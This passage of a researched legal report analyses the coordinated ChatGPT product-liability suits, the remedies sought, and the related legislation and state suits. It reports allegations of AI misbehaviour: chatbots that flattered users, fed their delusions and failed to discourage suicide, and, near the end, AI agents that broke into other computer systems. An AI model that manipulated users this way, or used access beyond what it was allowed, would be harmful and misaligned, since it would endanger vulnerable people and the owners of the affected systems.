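Murphy granted the petition on 3 February. His order stopped new motions over evidence and further challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over. This made OpenAI's request for a pause unnecessary. Lawyers still had to discuss any outstanding requests for evidence. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and assigned appeals to the First Appellate District, which covers the city.

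The order covers twelve cases: the original eight, First County Bank's, and three newer suits from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles counties. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) instead reported 13 cases, and *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reported 10. The count of 13 may include a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Murphy left out because he had no confirmation that her lawyers had given proper notice.

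### Why the Raines might object

Murphy recorded that the Raines and First County Bank opposed the petition but did not record their arguments. Edelson comes closest to explaining the opposition in Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026), published three weeks before the hearing, where he says, "The key way to win is to keep the cases simple." He was talking about how to present Raine, not about coordination, but a lawyer who thinks this way would be reluctant to group a case about one boy's death with cases involving disputed psychiatric diagnoses and a man's theory of faster-than-light travel.

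That can't be the whole explanation, because First County Bank's case is itself about delusions and involves a killing. The other likely reasons are time and control.

Raine was the oldest case. In mid-November the petitioners could fairly tell the court that all eight cases were at an early stage. But OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint eleven days later, and Murphy's instructions about outstanding evidence requests suggest that at least one case had progressed further by February. The family that files first has a good chance of getting the first trial, and with it the first verdict and most of the public attention. If the court combines their case with newer ones, the family may have to wait for those to catch up, and the judge may try a different case first.

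Control usually passes to a leadership team, whose members question the main witnesses and argue the shared motions. The Raines had chosen Edelson, but other lawyers might now make the most important arguments in their case. Courts also often pay the leaders for shared work out of other plaintiffs' recoveries. The Tech Justice Law Project had also left Raine only weeks before it signed the petition.

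Combining the cases would make rulings consistent, but if the one judge made a mistake about whether ChatGPT is a product, it would affect every family, at least until an appeal. If separate judges decide the question, some families may win on it while others lose.

Combining the cases did not necessarily leave the Raines worse off. The firms can share costs against a defendant that can afford almost any number of lawyers, and evidence that one firm finds can help all of them. A plaintiff who joins a group can also still get an individual trial. The recent $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube in *KGM v. Meta* came from one plaintiff's case within a coordinated California proceeding over social media. Murphy's decision looks right on efficiency, but the benefits go mainly to plaintiffs with newer cases, and the Raines bear more of the delay. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated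 as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* sensibly warned that the petition was "a partisan presentation".

### Suits outside the group

California's coordination procedure does not cover federal cases, so a plaintiff who can sue in federal court can stay out of the combined cases. Soelberg's estate did so on 29 December 2025, when the law firm Hagens Berman filed Lyons v. OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco. His mother's estate has a separate suit in the coordinated state proceeding in the same city.

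OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause Lyons under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a very similar state case in exceptional circumstances. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state proceeding would resolve every issue in the federal one, because Adams's case is about harm to another person and Lyons is about suicide. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew of, and OpenAI might have known of one danger but not the other. He added that the company's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting he had to defer to the state courts.

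Seeborg's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the petitioners' claim that the OpenAI cases had no other appreciable differences. But it doesn't show that Murphy was wrong, because the two judges applied different tests. Coordination requires that the cases share important questions, while OpenAI had to show Seeborg that the state case would almost certainly dispose of the federal one.

Edelson has used federal courts as well. On 29 April 2026 his firm filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in the Northern District of California over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI's staff had identified the killer as a threat months earlier and that its leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the police. Edelson PC (2026) describes the suits without saying why it chose that court. The families could have sued in state court in San Francisco, but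 their cases might then have ended up in the coordinated group. Avoiding coordination may not explain the choice, because in March the firm had already filed a case against Google over its Gemini chatbot in the same federal court, and that case was never a candidate for a group of ChatGPT cases. The Raines could not have taken their case to federal court as these plaintiffs did, because they and OpenAI come from the same state.

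### The coordinated cases by December 2026

The Judicial Council confirmed San Francisco as the site, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and the cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told him the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, as Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Microsoft had also become a defendant. Edelson's firm had been the first to name it in a chatbot death case, in the suit for Adams's estate.

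Schulman then approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel to handle communication with the court, and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) quotes him as expecting them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and reports that he said he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate. Judges often give such warnings, but these lawyers had started out on opposite sides of a motion.

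One of the co-leads is Rachel Lanier, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Lanier, who represents the Shamblins, signed the coordination petition and helped lead the trial team in *KGM v. Meta*. Her appointment gives Bergman's side an ally among the co-leads who recently helped persuade a jury that a technology company's design harmed a young person.

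Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October, and by 1 December the group had 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the October plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. Habib told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Their conversations took place in March and April, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the original argument that every case concerned the same version may no longer hold.

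OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims could fail in all 33 cases at once. If an appeal followed, a published decision by California's Court of Appeal would bind trial judges throughout the state. In early December 2026, the question was still open and no trial date was public.

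## What did the lawyers ask for, and how did the cases shape the 2025 debate?

The plaintiffs asked for money and for court orders that would change the chatbots for all users. By early December 2026, no judge had granted any of the broad orders, but companies and legislators had adopted weaker versions of several, some within weeks of a filing.

### Money

The Raines did not specify a total amount. They want punitive damages as well as damages for the wrongful death and survival claims. They also seek a refund under the Unfair Competition Law of about $80, because Adam had paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus since at least January 2025. Their request for an injunction relies on the same Unfair Competition Law claim.

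Punitive damages could be far larger, but they are hard to win in California. A plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. To collect from a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or senior manager took part in the conduct or approved it. Both firms therefore had a legal reason, besides publicity, to sue Altman. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the lawyers allege that he overruled the safety team's objections to the early launch of GPT-4o. Proving that would greatly strengthen their claim for punitive damages against OpenAI itself.

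Bergman's plaintiffs also wanted punitive damages from Character.AI. Garcia listed her ordinary losses in unusual detail, including the cost of her son's therapy, his subscription and her time off work. The Texas families asked for triple their economic and mental-anguish losses under the state's consumer law, according to the complaint that A.F. attached to her Senate testimony.

### Orders to change the products

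The Texas families made the most drastic demand, asking the court to take Character.AI offline for adults as well as children until the company proved it had fixed the defects. A judge could easily tell whether the app was offline, but would have to decide what counted as a fix.

The mildest remedy Garcia's lawyers proposed would have made Character.AI disclose how it had collected children's data. The harshest was "algorithmic disgorgement", which means deleting models that a company built with improperly obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has secured this remedy in settlements, including one with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. It is clear enough to enforce but very expensive, because the company would probably have to train a new model, since nobody can reliably remove one child's conversations from a trained one.

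The Raines request eight orders in their final list. A judge can enforce an order only if both sides can tell whether the company has obeyed it, and the eight differ considerably in how easy that would be.

| Order the Raines want | Could a judge enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Verify the age of ChatGPT users | Yes, once the order sets a method or an acceptable error rate |
| Require parental consent and provide parental controls for minors | Yes |
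| End a conversation automatically when it turns to self-harm or suicide methods | Mostly; testers could check, but the judge would have to define the trigger |
| Tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts | Mostly; software will miss some cases and misread others |
| Build in refusals that users cannot get round | No; no AI company can guarantee this |
| Display warnings about psychological dependency | Yes, once the court approves the wording |
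| Stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures | Partly; much advertising reaches adults and minors alike |
| Submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Yes |

Elsewhere in the complaint, the Raines ask OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors. This demand closely resembles Garcia's, and the Tech Justice Law Project worked on both cases. Edelson's firm kept the demand in the amended version of *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* after the Project left, but it still does not appear in the final list of demands.

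The November suits had to seek remedies that would work for adults. Parental controls would not have helped Zane Shamblin, who was 23, so his parents asked for reports to a user's emergency contacts. They also argued that safer designs were feasible, including one that refused or ended conversations about self-harm, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarised. Allan Brooks's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) opens with a much looser aim of "reasonable safeguards for consumers across all AI products". No court could enforce that as written, because OpenAI would not know what to build and the other companies that make AI products are not defendants.

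### A narrow order in four days

In April 2026, Edelson's firm obtained a court order against OpenAI four days after filing suit. Its client, a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe, alleged that GPT-4o had persuaded her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. He used the model to produce dozens of clinical-looking reports on her supposed psychological failings and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

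In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Doe's lawyers allege that OpenAI's software shut down a man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee restored it the next day. Doe reported the man to OpenAI in November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

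Doe sued on 9 April and asked for emergency orders the next day. She wanted OpenAI to block the man's account, prevent him from opening new ones, tell her if he tried to return and preserve his chat logs. The *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) also asked that OpenAI warn the police if it had reason to think him a threat. OpenAI agreed to block the account but rejected the rest, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs by 17 April.

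Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) quotes Edelson as saying the judge had needed "less than one business day to do what OpenAI refused to do for months". His statement leaves out that OpenAI had, by its own account, suspended the man on 8 April, before Doe sued. Still, the order made the voluntary suspension binding, and OpenAI had already reversed one ban on the same man. The logs may be more useful to Doe than the suspension, because she had never seen his side of the conversations and had built her complaint from what he sent her.

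Kahn could act quickly because the request concerned one account and anyone could check whether it was open. The permanent orders in Doe's complaint would be much harder to carry out. One would require safeguards that stop ChatGPT from reinforcing delusional beliefs. A judge would have to decide which beliefs are delusional, and OpenAI would have to recognise them among hundreds of millions of users.

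Even the narrow order raised a constitutional problem. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh objected that the man was not a party to the case, so nobody spoke for him at the hearing. OpenAI can drop a customer without raising a First Amendment issue, but a court that orders it to do so is restricting that person's access to information. OpenAI's lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision against a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh accepts that an emergency ban might be justified for someone a court has found to be both criminal and seriously ill. He also cautions against reading too much into the man's chat titles, since one that sounds like a plan to harm babies probably refers to the man's theories about sleep apnoea in pregnancy.

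### Two public campaigns

In 2025 Edelson's public case against OpenAI focused on one family and one company. In a single sentence, the Raine complaint attributes both OpenAI's rise in value from $86 billion to $300 billion and Adam's death to the same decision. In October the lawyers added that OpenAI and Altman had continued to mislead the public since the filing. That allegation supports the request for an injunction, which depends on ongoing conduct, but it has no bearing on why Adam died.

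Bergman presented the November suits as a pattern. His Social Media Victims Law Center announced them on 6 November 2025 in a release that gave a short life story for each of the seven users. It quoted him as saying that OpenAI had designed its product "to blur the line between tool and companion" for the sake of engagement and market share. Engagement is also the central idea in his social media cases. Meetali Jain had openly compared Character.AI with other online platforms when she and Bergman filed Garcia. In a Tech Justice Law Project release, she said families already knew the dangers of online platforms, but with Character.AI "the platform itself is the predator".

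The comparison helps with juries and legislators who already believe that social media companies designed their apps to be hard to stop using. It fits ChatGPT less well, because a social network that sells advertising earns more when people scroll for longer, while in 2025 OpenAI earned most of its money from subscriptions and every extra message added to its computing costs. The lawyers can answer that attached users keep paying and that a large user base attracts investors, which is a plausible but less direct motive.

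Seven cases filed on one day are harder to dismiss as a freak event than one, but they also let the defendant choose which weak points to attack. A single case is easier to remember, but OpenAI could concentrate on the details of Adam's history. Edelson later filed several cases together too, bringing seven Tumbler Ridge suits at once in April 2026.

Both firms published details of suicide methods that prevention guidelines tell journalists to omit. The lawyers need those details in a complaint, because they have to prove what ChatGPT supplied. Bergman's centre also included them in a press release, where they seem unnecessary.

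### What changed, and why

Before Raine, the Texas suit led the state's attorney general to investigate Character.AI, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. This was the first official response that a source attributes to one of the cases. The centre had advised Garcia's side, so it has a reason to claim influence, but the dates support its account. The investigation opened in December 2024, three days after the suit, though it also covered fourteen other companies.

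On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post that mentioned recent cases of people in crisis but did not name the Raines. On 2 September the company promised parental controls within a month, and released them on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, switch off memory and receive an alert if OpenAI detected signs of acute distress. Some of this work may have begun before August, but the suit very likely determined when OpenAI announced it. The controls fall short of the Raines' demands because they protect only teenagers who agree to link their accounts.

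Only timing connects the suits to the FTC's inquiry. On 11 September, sixteen days after Raine was filed, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The Center for Humane Technology lists earlier appeals to the FTC among the effects of Garcia. But Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, which would have been reason enough for an inquiry.

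Matthew Raine, Edelson's client, testified at the Senate hearing on 16 September alongside Garcia and A.F., two of Bergman's clients. The Social Media Victims Law Center announced its three new suits against Character.AI the same day. The firm said in its release that it filed all three that day, but Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported that the filings were spread over Monday and Tuesday. The lawyers had evidently prepared for the hearing date.

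The two camps also used similar language. Garcia told the senators that children's emotional dependence "means market dominance", and the Raine complaint had used nearly the same phrase about OpenAI's users three weeks earlier. A.F. asked for measures that no judge in her case could have ordered, including safety testing and neutral certification before any company releases an AI tool. She also wanted clear liability for AI products, as there is for "unsafe consumer goods".

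Two of the senators she addressed, Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people injured by them sue the makers, which would settle the question Judge Conway faced in Garcia. On 28 October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. The hearing connects both bills to the families. Neither bill became law in 2025.

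California acted sooner, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 243 on 13 October. Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill that January. Garcia campaigned for it publicly, so its connection to her case is well documented. Since 1 January 2026, operators of companion chatbots have had to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software. An injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require a chatbot to end a conversation.

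Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. He feared it would amount to banning minors from using companion chatbots at all. Legislators had introduced both bills months before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit can at most have added urgency.

On 29 October, the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. This was the largest change any company made that year, and the closest to what Bergman's clients had wanted. The company attributed it to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not credit the lawsuits. But five of Bergman's suits were pending against the company, and much of the reporting was about them. The suits' effect can't be separated from the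 regulators'. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the Kentucky Attorney General's office later described the change as only partial.

### Do tragic cases make bad rules?

A court hears from a family that lost someone, but not from the people a chatbot helped. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An order to end all such conversations would affect every one of them, and nobody has shown that it would save lives on balance. Mandatory reports to parents could endanger a child whose parents are causing the distress. Age checks may require adults to hand over identity documents.

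The seven November suits can show that the harm happens, but they also cannot show how common it is. Ortutay's (2025) *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* reports that Daniel Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group not involved in the suits, said they revealed what happens when companies rush out products without safeguards. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In 1988, for example, a California appeal court rejected a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide.

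But the comparison with a record leaves out the feature the families are suing over, which is that a chatbot replies to its user. Legislators in 2025 were also more cautious than the plaintiffs. California required a protocol where the Raines had asked for a cut-off, and Newsom rejected the broader bill for reasons similar to the critics'. The suits also revealed facts that legislators could not easily have obtained, such as how often OpenAI's software had flagged one boy's messages. OpenAI released its estimate of users at risk two months after Raine.

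The objection is stronger against the injunctions than against the claims for damages. If OpenAI has to pay damages for a death, its engineers and clinicians can still choose how to prevent another. An order requiring a fixed list of features would impose on every user remedies that lawyers drafted around one case.

### The states sue

State governments acted next. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot output. Bergman's November suits had added allegations about delusions, but only the timing links those suits to the letter. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case by a state.

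Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), reads only "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. Florida was using those controls, the company's main concession to parents after *Raine*, as evidence against it.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages. Many of their factual allegations also appear in Raine and the November suits, including sycophancy, imitation of human emotion, dependency, rushed safety testing, and failures to discourage suicide or delusions.

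The states' main accusation, unlike the families', is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The Raines had made the same accusation in their Unfair Competition Law claim, which was worth about $80 to them. It is worth far more to a state, which can usually seek a penalty for each violation and doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, the hardest part of the families' cases.

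They also go beyond the families' claims. They accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Garcia had made the same complaint about Character.AI, but Bernard and Hendrix trace it to the states' recent litigation against Meta. They also cite AI agents that broke into other computer systems, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of such agents. With Florida's suit, judges in nine states will now consider many of the same allegations, and none has to follow the others' rulings.
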